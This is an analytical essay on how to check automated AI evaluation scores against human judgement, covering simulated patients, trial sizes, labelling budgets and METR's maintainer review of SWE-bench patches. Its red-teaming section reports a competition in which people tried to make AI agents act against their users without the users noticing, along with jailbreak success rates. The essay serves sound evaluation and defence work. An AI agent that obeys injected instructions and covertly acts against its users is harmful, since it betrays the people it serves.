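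Newer models still have this problem. *The Average Patient* (November 2026) had 17 models answer psychiatric questionnaires as simulated patients and compared them with real respondents who had the same total score. The simulated patients' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less. On most questionnaires they reported nearly every symptom at a middling level, whereas real people with the same total might have a few severe symptoms and no others. Using larger models, reasoning, different prompts or published personas did not close the gap. For a medical chatbot, the unusual patients matter most. A simulated traveller who mentions some pain, some swelling and some worry is an easier case for the chatbot than a woman who types only "leg sore".

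Simulated users are still useful for finding faults before anyone recruits participants, since an agent that fails with a cooperative customer will probably fail with a difficult one. The agent's success rate with simulated users is an automated score, so a team can also correct it using results from people. The team would run every scenario with simulated users and a random sample of the scenarios with people as well, then use prediction-powered inference (PPI) to adjust for the difference. It needs enough scenarios to get a precise estimate, and the people have to resemble the product's users.

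### Results for superseded models

Developers have usually replaced the models in a study with human participants by the time it is published. The Oxford trial came out in 2026 but tested models from 2024. A developer can fairly object that its results are weak evidence about this year's chatbot.

The usual reply is that such studies measure the gap between a model's score and its performance in use, which a better score doesn't automatically close. This reply is strong for the Oxford trial. The models already identified 94.9% of the conditions when they had the full scenario, so more medical knowledge could add only about 5 points. The rest of the loss arose in the conversation, which the automated score didn't measure. But newer models may also be better at conversation, so the gap has to be measured again. The METR experiments are a good reason to be careful, because METR no longer treats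 the 19% slowdown as a current figure for AI tools.

Nobody appears to have repeated the Oxford trial with newer models, but there is some evidence that one cause of the gap it found persists. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) sent vague opening messages to three models in July 2026, including "leg sore maybe pulled it" from a patient with a swollen calf after a long ride. All three gave advice for a strained muscle before asking about the risk of a clot. Across four cases, the models gave home-care advice before hearing any answer from the patient in 9 of 12 conversations. When the researchers told them to start with the questions most likely to change the urgency, this fell to 0 of 12, although the models still didn't reliably uncover the decisive facts. The patients' messages were scripted, so the study measured the models' behaviour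 and not what people would have done next. It suggests that developers could reduce part of the gap with better instructions.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) invited 5,960 US adults to a trial comparing an ordinary chatbot with two versions of an agent that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated conversations with the agents as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient, and users of the agents more often said they felt prepared. This agreement gives the developer some reason to use clinicians' ratings to predict how prepared users will feel. It doesn't show whether the appointments went better, because users answered the survey straight after the conversation. Their sense of being prepared may also be mistaken, since the developers in Becker and colleagues' study felt that AI had helped them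 when it had slowed them down.

The benefit of AI to physicians seems to have grown across three randomised trials summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), though the trials used different tasks and so aren't a clean measure of progress. In 2024, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In 2025, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In 2026, physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. In the 2025 and 2026 trials, physicians with AI didn't clearly outperform the AI alone, so they were still not getting everything the AI could contribute.

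In programming, the gap has probably shrunk for individual tasks, but some of it may have moved to other parts of the work, such as code review. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Developers produced more code, but the firms' software output didn't rise to match. With AI agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. Firms chose when to adopt the tools, so the study is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial, but it measures the output of whole firms, which a trial of single tasks can't do.

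METR has since tried a design better suited to rapid change. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, gave every participant eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. Participants were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason developers had for refusing to take part. The pilot therefore can't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI, but a series of such comparisons could test whether each rise in a benchmark score comes with a gain for users.

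## What human studies and red teaming cost, and how to divide a budget

Trials and user feedback mostly cover people who use a system in good faith. Developers pay for red teaming to learn what the system does when someone tries to misuse it. Red teaming shares a budget with expert labels and trial participants, so a team has to decide how much to spend on each.

### What red teamers contribute

Red teamers find kinds of failure that nobody had written a test for. They also produce difficult conversations that people can label and then use to check a safety classifier, a program that marks outputs as harmful or harmless.

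In an early, large red-teaming exercise, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*) had 324 US crowdworkers try to make Anthropic's models say harmful things, which produced 38,961 conversations. At each turn the worker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic used these choices to train a model that scores how harmless an answer is. The workers also rated each attack's success from 0 to 4.

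Three other people then reviewed a sample of 1,000 conversations. Agreement among all four raters was low, with a kappa of 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 after the researchers reduced it to success or failure. The three reviewers agreed somewhat more with each other, at 0.55. Some workers had asked how to make weapons or drugs, and the researchers didn't know whether those workers could tell a working recipe from a made-up one.

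*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition in which 464 people tried to make AI agents act against their users without the users noticing. They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

People wrote these attacks, but the organisers used software to determine which had worked. It checked the agent's actions and, in most scenarios, also scored the agent's final reply out of 10. The organisers kept the pass mark from earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. A developer who wanted to check a classifier on these conversations would still have to pay people to read a sample.

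### Why attack success is not a rate of harm

Participants in the competition succeeded in 3.2% of all their attempts, or 12.8% of the 67,634 they chose to submit for judging. We can't tell from either figure how often users will be harmed, because that also depends on how many people attack the system and how hard they try.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks, because participants knew exactly which action they had to trigger and could read the conversation up to that point, which real attackers usually can't. But that claim is too strong for the averages, because open competitions attract many inexperienced people, who lower the average, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out. A skilled attacker could therefore do better than 8.5%.

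Success rates are also hard to compare. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a paper that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. The first method got 392 responses per request and, in effect, succeeded if any of them was harmful, while the second got one response. A request that draws a harmful response 1% of the time has a 98% chance of drawing at least one in 392 tries. In another study, the requests classed as harmful included one for tips on using adult dating apps.

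The automated judge can also underestimate the attack success rate on one system and overestimate it on another. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of the attacks on each of two systems succeed, but a judge that is 80% accurate on both systems gives success rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other.

A classifier that works well on red-team conversations may also be wrong about most of the answers it flags in ordinary ones. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. About 95% of its flags will be correct in a red-team exercise where 30% of answers are harmful, but only about 4% will be correct in ordinary use if 0.1% of answers are harmful.

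For these reasons, red teaming gives stronger evidence that a failure is possible than of how often it happens. One confirmed successful attack is enough to prove the possibility, and the developer can then write a test for that failure.

### How researchers check their classifiers

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets. Most trusted human judgement more than a model's, but only eight used any in their evaluations. One hired crowdworkers to check whether an automatic classifier was good enough. Others asked students or colleagues to look at outputs, and most had no criteria for choosing annotators.

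All 22 interviewees had a background in computer science, and none had worked with experts from other fields on red teaming. One, who was working abroad, couldn't decide whether requests about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law at home. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the interviews provide little evidence of what AI companies do.

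Published papers show a similar pattern. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers and found that 39 used a classifier, 35 an LLM judge and 13 human annotators, often in combination. Twenty-three did not define harm. The researchers then ran eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models, and one of the researchers labelled every response by hand.

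The attack success rates the evaluators measured for a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and their agreement with the human labels (kappa) ranged from 0.21 to 0.81. By the human labels, the two models were about equally vulnerable (4.2% and 5.0%). One evaluator put Llama 2 at 4.4% and Llama 3 at 1.9%, while another put them at 3.5% and 7.7%. The second evaluator had flagged 34 harmless responses from Llama 3, nearly all of them refusals, mostly of requests about weapons. Wan and colleagues recommend checking an evaluator on a small labelled sample and reporting the annotators' expertise. Their own labels come from one person, so they are a reference point that may itself contain errors.

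It matters which responses go into that sample. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on attacked models' responses. Its researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and bought the rest through a labelling company, whose workers had to pass a ten-question quiz. To save money, they labelled only responses that one automated judge had already flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed with the flag in 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages the wrong way round.)

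Four other judges then did little better than chance on a balanced subset of these responses. That is a serious problem for anyone who relies on flags, but it doesn't mean the judges do as badly in general, because the sample leaves out everything the original judge passed, including many plain refusals. In Wan and colleagues' test, which included such responses, all eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040.

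Labelling only flagged responses also can't show how many harmful ones the judge missed. Suppose a judge flags 500 of 10,000 responses, and people label a random 200 of the flagged ones and a random 200 of the others. They find 44 harmful responses among the flagged ones (22%) and two among the others (1%). From these rates, the team estimates that the judge caught 110 harmful responses and missed 95. Because the second estimate is based on only two cases, the number missed could be anywhere from about 10 to 340, but a team that had labelled only flagged responses would have assumed it was zero.

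### What people cost

Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their workers $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations. At that rate, 38,961 conversations would cost about $58,000 to $74,000, not counting platform fees, reviewers or Anthropic's staff. The team paid workers from a freelance site $20 an hour. Specialists charge more. At an assumed $100 an hour, a label that takes a physician 15 minutes might cost $25. Comparing two long pieces of professional work, like those in GDPval, takes over an hour, so it would cost more than $100 at the same rate.

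Prizes can look cheaper than wages because they leave most of the work unpaid, and the organisers still need staff to build the scenarios and run the site. Dziemian and colleagues' competition had a $40,000 prize pool, or less than $5 per successful attack. An earlier one, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), offered $171,800 over about a month.

For researchers, time is often a bigger obstacle than money. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) asked 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics to rate, from 0 to 4, how much various barriers had affected their research with people. Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3, lack of participants 1.8 and ethics compliance 1.0.

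The researchers also interviewed 17 people. One had planned a neuroscience study of people using AI, estimated to cost $300,000, but had to drop it after losing a grant. Another estimated that a purely computational paper would cost under $1,000. These are two people's estimates, and neuroscience is an expensive kind of human research, so the 300-to-1 ratio isn't typical.

Recruitment can fail in ways that people don't anticipate when they set a budget. One interviewee needed people with very specific qualifications, attracted scammers and had to recruit several times. Three who worked on health had trouble reaching medical specialists or patients. Another interviewee thought a field study, which depends on partner organisations, might take ten times as long and yield a smaller sample.

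Ethics review slows research at universities, while companies and non-profits often have no formal review process. One non-profit paid for student fellowships at universities so that the research could go through review there.

A trial also needs people who can run it. Someone who helped set up a trial of AI assistance in biology concluded in a METR post (2026) that the main barrier to more trials was talent, especially in operations, rather than cost. Some of the preparation could be reused across studies. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners, and the solutions it describes include standard libraries of tasks and testing infrastructure with version numbers.

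Studies of sensitive subjects require security. Dziemian and colleagues gave each AI company the attacks on its own models, shared the full data with government institutes in the UK and US, and published only 95 attacks, none of which had worked on a closed model. Researchers outside the companies can also lose access to the models. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed someone whose laboratory was cut off by OpenAI because its red-teaming study had broken the terms of use. A team should agree on access with the provider before it hires anyone.

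Reading harmful material can distress people, and protecting them takes staff time. Ganguli and colleagues warned workers about the content and encouraged them to choose topics they could tolerate. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it, talk to each other and the research staff in a group chat, and fill in a survey on their well-being after every ten tasks. They generally reported few negative emotions, and some said they enjoyed the work. But the survey was optional, and people upset by the material may have left without answering.

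Automated runs can be expensive too. Weidinger and colleagues report that running HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours on A100 chips for the open ones, although two companies let the researchers use their models for free. The fees alone would have paid for 1,520 expert labels at $25 each.

### How many people a trial needs

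Suppose half of the people who use a search engine make the right decision about their symptoms, and a developer hopes that a chatbot will raise this to 60%. The number of participants needed in each arm is:

n = 7.849 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 7.849 reflects the usual 5% significance threshold and 80% power, where 80% power means the trial will detect a true difference of this size four times out of five. For success rates of 50% and 60%, the result is 7.849 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 385 people per arm. At $30 each, the 770 participants cost $23,100 before staff time.

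| Success rates to tell apart | People per arm | Payments at $30 each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 91 | $5,460 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 | $23,100 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,562 | $93,720 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,316 | $138,960 |

Halving the difference that a trial must detect roughly quadruples its cost. Trials are a poor way to look for unusual harms because detecting a change in a rare outcome is expensive, even when the AI system doubles the outcome's frequency.

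Participants who break the rules also make a trial more expensive. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, warns that people in the control arm may use commercial AI tools after hours or see AI-generated text in ordinary search results. If a fifth of the control arm does so and gets the full benefit of AI, the arm's success rate rises from 50% to 52%. The difference between the arms then shrinks from 10 points to 8, and the trial needs 601 people per arm, or about $36,000 in payments.

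Studies can recruit far fewer people if each person does several tasks, some with AI and some without. METR's first study of programmers needed only 16 people because they worked on 246 tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used only five people, who tried to reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers, and still found a statistically significant benefit from an AI agent. But the study was too small to show whether the agent helped in every field or only in some. The five also wrote the paper and knew when they were using AI, so they may have worked in ways that favored the results they expected.

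Some researchers think that small studies shouldn't aim for statistical significance. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) tried out a laboratory protocol on volunteers and found that those without AI could mostly complete it, which left AI little room to help. The paper concluded that such studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour instead of testing whether it helps.

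This is good advice for a pilot, which can expose an unsuitable task before anyone pays 770 people to do it. But a description of a few volunteers can't settle whether a product improves decisions on average. STREAM asks researchers to report what a small study has the statistical power to show, so that readers can tell whether there was no effect or too few people to detect one.

### Dividing a labelling budget

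Suppose a team wants to know what share of a chatbot's answers physicians would accept. Buying 400 physician labels at $25 each costs $10,000. The team could instead buy 200 labels for $5,000, have an LLM judge score 5,000 answers (including the labelled ones) at 2 cents each for $100, and combine the labels and scores with prediction-powered inference. The total would be $5,100.

The value of the cheaper plan depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the physicians' labels. By the formula for effective sample size, the 200 labels are worth about 472 if ρ² is 0.6, but only about 248 if it is 0.2. With the better judge, the team gets a more precise answer for about half the money. With the worse one, it has to buy more labels to match the original plan:

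| Plan with the precision of 400 labels | Physicians' labels | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 400 | $10,000 |
| Judge with ρ² = 0.2 | about 325 | about $8,200 |
| Judge with ρ² = 0.6 | about 168 | about $4,300 |

These totals leave out the labels needed to tune the judge. Eighty labels would cost $2,000, more than the worse judge saves. That judge saves money overall only if the team can reuse it, and even then each new model needs new labels to correct the scores.

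The best split between labels and judge scores follows from the same formula. If a label costs c_H and a judge score costs c_J, the most precise estimate for a fixed budget comes from this ratio:

labels / judge scores = √[(c_J / c_H) × (1 − ρ²) / ρ²]

For the better judge, this gives one label for every 43 scores. A team with $5,100 would buy about 197 labels and 8,500 scores, equivalent to about 476 labels. Buying 200 labels and 5,000 scores is equivalent to 472 labels, which is almost as good, so the team doesn't need to calculate the split exactly.

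The split matters more when the judge is expensive, for example if it has to read long records of an agent's work and costs $1 per score. Spending $5,100 on labels alone would buy 204. At a ρ² of 0.6, the best way to split that money is to buy about 164 labels and 1,000 scores, which together are worth about 329 labels. At a ρ² of 0.2, even the best split is worth only about 211 labels.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a similar rule and reports that, in one case, expensive reference labels for 5% of the answers were enough to rank systems with 94% accuracy, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. Few teams would label everything, so this overstates what most would save. By the paper's formula, the most precise split of the budget would have paid for reference labels on about 17% of the answers. The researchers chose 5% to save money, which is reasonable for ranking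 systems but less so for reporting how often a system is wrong.

A team can save more by choosing which answers people label. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) develops rules for requesting an expensive label only when it is worth the price, for example when the cheap rater is likely to be wrong. The estimate stays unbiased as long as every answer has a known chance of selection above zero and the team weights each label by the inverse of that chance, so an answer with a 1 in 10 chance counts ten times. Weighting can't correct the bias if the team simply picks answers that look interesting, because their chances of selection are unknown.

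### Automated red teaming

Red teams can also save money by having software write the attacks. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analysed attempts at a set of AI security challenges. Users who automated at least some of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Only 3–5% of users automated anything.

The users chose their own methods, and those who can write a program to attack a model probably know more about models, so part of this gap may reflect skill. Fully automated attempts succeeded more often than mixed ones (76.9% against 63.1%), but people may have stepped in by hand mainly when their program was failing. Because each challenge had a set goal, the figures are good evidence that automation helps to reach a known target, but they don't measure how well it finds new kinds of failure.

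Automated red teaming can find some failures. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), a model wrote test questions that led a chatbot to leak private training data and give out hospital phone numbers as its own. The paper calls the method one tool among many needed. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) argued that testing by hand is slow, needs skilled staff and can miss whole lines of attack, and that automation works best when people direct it.

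Automated red teaming usually relies on an automated judge to recognise success, and that judge can be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that human ratings of harm didn't rise as the automated attacks progressed. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms. Software that makes thousands of attempts will eventually produce something that the judge wrongly flags, so cheaper attacks can increase the need for human labels.

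People also think of harms that a prepared list leaves out. Ganguli and colleagues gave their reviewers 20 topic tags, and the reviewers often chose "Other". One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues began by reading an online forum where users discussed how to "tame" a social chatbot. Another used a model to write prompts on a wide range of topics, but added human-written prompts because those were subtler.

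But a large group of testers can still miss many kinds of attack. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that involved writing code, although their models could write it, and Anthropic's staff informally found successful kinds of attack that appeared in none of the 38,961 conversations. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some repeatedly filled in a template to earn money faster. Another thousand conversations from the same people would probably have added little, so the money would have been better spent on a few testers with different expertise.

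*The Attacker Moves Second* considers both human and automated red teaming important but warns against comparing their success rates per attempt, since software may make many times more attempts at a much lower cost each. The cost per new kind of failure confirmed by a person is more useful for budgeting. On that measure, it makes sense to have people explore first and then use software to measure how widely each failure occurs. People should then label a random sample of the results, including some that the judge passed.

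### What to pay for first

A team should begin by writing down the decision it faces and which trial result would change that decision. If the team would launch the product whatever the trial found, the trial is a waste of money. Otherwise, the team can roughly calculate how much the trial is worth. If a mistaken launch would cost $1 million and the trial would cut the chance of one from 20% to 10%, the trial is worth up to $100,000.

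User feedback alone is enough when users can judge the result themselves, mistakes do little harm and the team can easily reverse the change. A new page layout or a faster but slightly shorter answer meets these conditions, and an A/B test of either costs little. A change in the chatbot's personality doesn't meet them, as the GPT-4o update showed.

A team should pay experts to review a sample of answers when it needs to know whether the answers are correct or safe and users can't tell. A typical case is choosing between two models for a medical chatbot. The team should look for labels it already has before buying more. If the system handles dangerous subjects or can act on a user's behalf, the experts should spend some of their time red teaming it.

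A trial is justified when the claim is about people, such as that patients make better decisions or students learn more, and when being wrong would be serious or hard to undo. METR's post on the biology trial suggests that a trial can sometimes come after release. If a company keeps control of its model and misuse is unlikely, it can tighten safeguards when the results arrive a few months later. This doesn't work if the release is irreversible, as when a company publishes a model's weights for anyone to download.

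A clinic with $10,000 can't afford the 770-person trial, but it can still buy several kinds of evidence about its chatbot:

| Purchase | Cost |
|---|---|
| 80 physician labels to tune the judge | $2,000 |
| 200 physician labels and 5,000 judge scores | $5,100 |
| 20 hours of red teaming by clinicians at $100 an hour | $2,000 |
| 30 people who try the chatbot on set cases, at $30 each | $900 |

A $900 study of thirty people is too small to compare the chatbot with a search engine, but it could reveal a large gap between the physicians' ratings and what patients do.

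## Reading a score once it has been anchored

A clinic that compares its chatbot's automated score with physicians' labels might learn that a score of 80% means the chatbot works only 60% of the time. How much this matters depends on what the score is for. Before launching the chatbot, the clinic needs to know the *level*, which is how often the system works. To choose between two chatbots, it only needs the *ranking*, which is which system is better. For people who forecast AI progress, the *trend*, or how fast systems improve, matters most.

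Anchoring can change the level of a score, the ranking of chatbots or the trend across versions, but it doesn't always change all three. If the automated score is 20 points too high for every chatbot, correcting it lowers the level but doesn't change the ranking or the number of points by which new versions improve. If the score is 20 points too high for one chatbot and 10 for another, correcting it may also change the ranking. If physicians would accept half as many answers as the automated judge does, whichever chatbot wrote them, the ranking stays the same but the trend in points is halved, so a rise from 60% to 80% becomes a rise from 30% to 40%.

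### Would a maintainer merge it?

In March 2026, METR published a study of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for AI coding agents. The benchmark's 500 problems are issues reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the issue report and the code and writes a *patch*, a proposed change. The patch counts as correct if the changed code passes a set of tests, including those that came with the original human fix. In a real project, a maintainer reads the patch and decides whether to merge it.

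METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, covering 95 of the benchmark's issues. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and rated how close the patch was to being mergeable. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written it. They saw different models' patches for the same issue in separate rounds, and METR found no sign that seeing an issue repeatedly made them harsher.

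Some of the rules favoured the AI models. METR removed leftover debugging files from the patches and told the maintainers to overlook a lack of proper tests. But the models had only one attempt and got no feedback, whereas people usually revise a patch after review.

METR counted any patch that failed the automated tests as rejected. On average, the models' automated scores were 34.9 points higher than the share of their patches that the maintainers would merge (standard error 2.2). The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches included poor style, damage to other code, and failure to fix the reported problem. Simon Ritter, a software executive interviewed for LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), attributed many of the style rejections to personal opinion, but that can't explain the rejection of patches that left the problem unfixed.

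### The human-patch baseline

Maintainers also reject good work, so METR had them review 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR then divided each model's merge rate by this figure. A model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 34% / 68% = 50%, meaning that maintainers accepted its patches half as often as the human ones. The adjustment reduces the average gap to 24.2 points (standard error 2.7).

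The two gaps imply the underlying averages. Dividing a merge rate m by 0.68 raises it by about 0.47m. This narrowed the gap by 10.7 points, so m is about 23%. The average automated score was therefore about 58%, and the adjusted merge rate about 34%. The maintainers accepted about 40% of the patches that passed the tests, or 59% after the adjustment. METR says in its summary that roughly half of these patches would not be merged even after the adjustment, but the share implied by these averages is closer to four in ten.

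The division is a special case of the Rogan–Gladen correction. It treats 68% as the maintainers' sensitivity, the share of good patches that they accept, and assumes that they never accept a bad one. If they accepted a tenth of the bad ones, the share of good patches among those that passed the tests would be:

(0.40 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.68 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.58 ≈ 52%

The gap would then be about 28 points instead of 24. Maintainers do sometimes accept bad patches. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at 30 merged patches that AI agents had written to speed up code, and nine of them brought no significant gain or made the code slower.

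The division also assumes that the maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. METR acknowledges that the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which were already in the projects' code. If they had recognised none and accepted only 60% of the human patches, the models' adjusted average would be 38% and the gap about 20 points. A maintainer who recognised an AI's style and disliked AI-written code would also make the gap look too large.

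METR's second measure depends less on this assumption. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, which means many of their rejections were over final details. When METR also applied that 80% standard to AI patches, automated scores were still 23.8 points too high before any adjustment (standard error 2.0). Rejections over final details therefore can't account for most of the gap.

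METR's standard error understates the uncertainty in the gap. With only 47 human patches, their true acceptance rate could be from about 54% to 80%, and METR left this uncertainty out of its intervals. Including it widens the 95% interval for the adjusted gap from 19–29 points to roughly 16–33. The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one pytest maintainer took part in the study, so we can't tell whether pytest's larger gap is due to the project's standards or to that maintainer's own strictness.

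The unadjusted 23% is the right figure for how often a maintainer would merge a patch exactly as the AI wrote it. The adjusted 34% is better for judging patch quality, because it allows for the maintainers' tendency to reject good work. It would be a mistake to read 58% as the share of issues the models can resolve to a maintainer's satisfaction.

METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems with style and project standards, and it didn't test what happens when an agent can respond to a review, so it doesn't claim that the models are incapable of writing mergeable code. It does say that the gap makes its earlier finding, that AI slowed down experienced developers, slightly less surprising.

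### Who comes first

METR also converted the results into *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

| Model | Horizon by automated tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
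| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes first on both measures, but GPT-5 drops from second to joint last. METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than the Anthropic models'. The exact horizons are unreliable because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length and METR had to extrapolate. GPT-5's second place meant little, since 61 of its patches passed the tests, compared with 60 for Opus 4 and 63 for Sonnet 4.5. A buyer who saw only the test results would have thought GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 about equally good, but the maintainers' decisions suggest Sonnet 4.5 was better.

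Rankings are fragile when the leaders are close together. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write stricter tests for the same benchmark. Of 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests, 19.78% failed the new ones. In one case, the original test had tried only text passwords, so 25 patches passed even though they didn't handle other kinds, such as numbers.

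Under the stricter tests, the agents' scores fell by an average of 14.56 points. The ranking changed because the losses were uneven. Among the top four agents, which had started within 2 points of each other, losses ranged from 12.0 to 16.6 points. The leader dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and finished fifth, while the runner-up took first place with 65.4%. Stricter tests are still an automated metric, so these results don't show which agent the maintainers would prefer.

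Even errors that hardly affect the scores can change the ranking. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to the benchmark and fixed the program that reads the test results. This removed seven patches from the total of the first-placed agent, which had solved 55% of the 500 problems, and three from that of the second-placed agent, which had solved 54.2%. By subtraction, the two agents were then tied at 268. A change of about one percentage point would not matter to someone deciding whether to use either agent.

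### How fast models improve

METR's evidence on the trend is much weaker than its evidence on the level. After the adjustment, merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automated scores, with a standard error of 5.5, so the 95% interval runs from about 1 point a year faster to 20 points slower. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, which removed GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and the interval widened to between 20 points a year faster and 28 points slower. For scikit-learn alone, merge rates rose faster than automated scores.

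The unadjusted difference, 15.5 points a year with a standard error of 4.6, looks more convincing, but it gives no sign that passing the tests had become a poorer guide to merging. METR's two figures imply that automated scores rose by about 28 points a year and unadjusted merge rates by about 13. If the maintainers had accepted the same 40% of test-passing patches from every model, merge rates would still have risen more slowly than automated scores, by 0.40 × 28, or about 11 points a year. The slower rise is therefore about what a constant acceptance rate would produce.

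The graph covers only five models, so it is easy to read too much into it. The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* removed one model at a time, used the others to predict its merge rate, and found that a flat line predicted better than METR's rising one. The post concluded that models hadn't improved at programming for over a year. But the flat line's typical error was about 10 points and the rising line's was about 11, which is too small a difference to support that conclusion. A line fitted to four noisy data points can easily predict worse than their average, even if the models are improving.

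Joel Becker, one of the study's researchers, thinks that fast progress closes such gaps quickly. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports his view that AI capabilities double every three to six months. At that pace, a model with a horizon of 8 minutes would reach 50 minutes in about 8 to 16 months. That doesn't mean test results will match maintainers' judgements by then, since the automated horizon would also have grown.

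Extending METR's trend would require maintainers to judge newer models' patches in the same way. The nearest thing so far is a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks for which more than 20 maintainers wrote the criteria a patch must meet before they would merge it. In June 2026 the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the hardest 50 tasks. These scores can't be added to METR's trend because the tasks and marking are different. The marking is also automated, partly with an LLM judge, and the announcement doesn't compare the scores with maintainers' blind decisions on the same patches.

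### When the score is too low

A test can also fail a patch that works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82.

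The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that required one particular way of writing the solution. For example, one set of tests requires a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentions, so a working patch that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered things that the description left out. One human fix dealt with three reported bugs, but the AI models were told about only one and had to pass tests for all three.

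If all 82 problems were impossible, a perfect agent would score at most about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so an agent that failed about a fifth of the problems could have been close to the maximum. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. It had probably seen the answers, since all the leading models that OpenAI tested could recall original fixes or exact details of some problems. A score on this benchmark can therefore be too low because of bad tests or too high because the model has memorized answers.

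METR had assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had them review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%). This figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 59.4%, because OpenAI looked only at problems that a strong model often failed, where bad tests would be concentrated. OpenAI also counted flawed problems, whereas METR counted patches good enough to merge, and a patch that fails an unfair test can still be badly written.

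METR's figure is also very uncertain, because one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, and METR didn't choose the patches at random. About 42% of all the AI patches failed the tests. If maintainers would have accepted one in 27 of those (3.7%), the adjusted gap would fall from 24 points to about 22, and if they would have accepted 19%, it would fall to about 12. Unfair tests could therefore offset as much as half of METR's gap, though probably much less.

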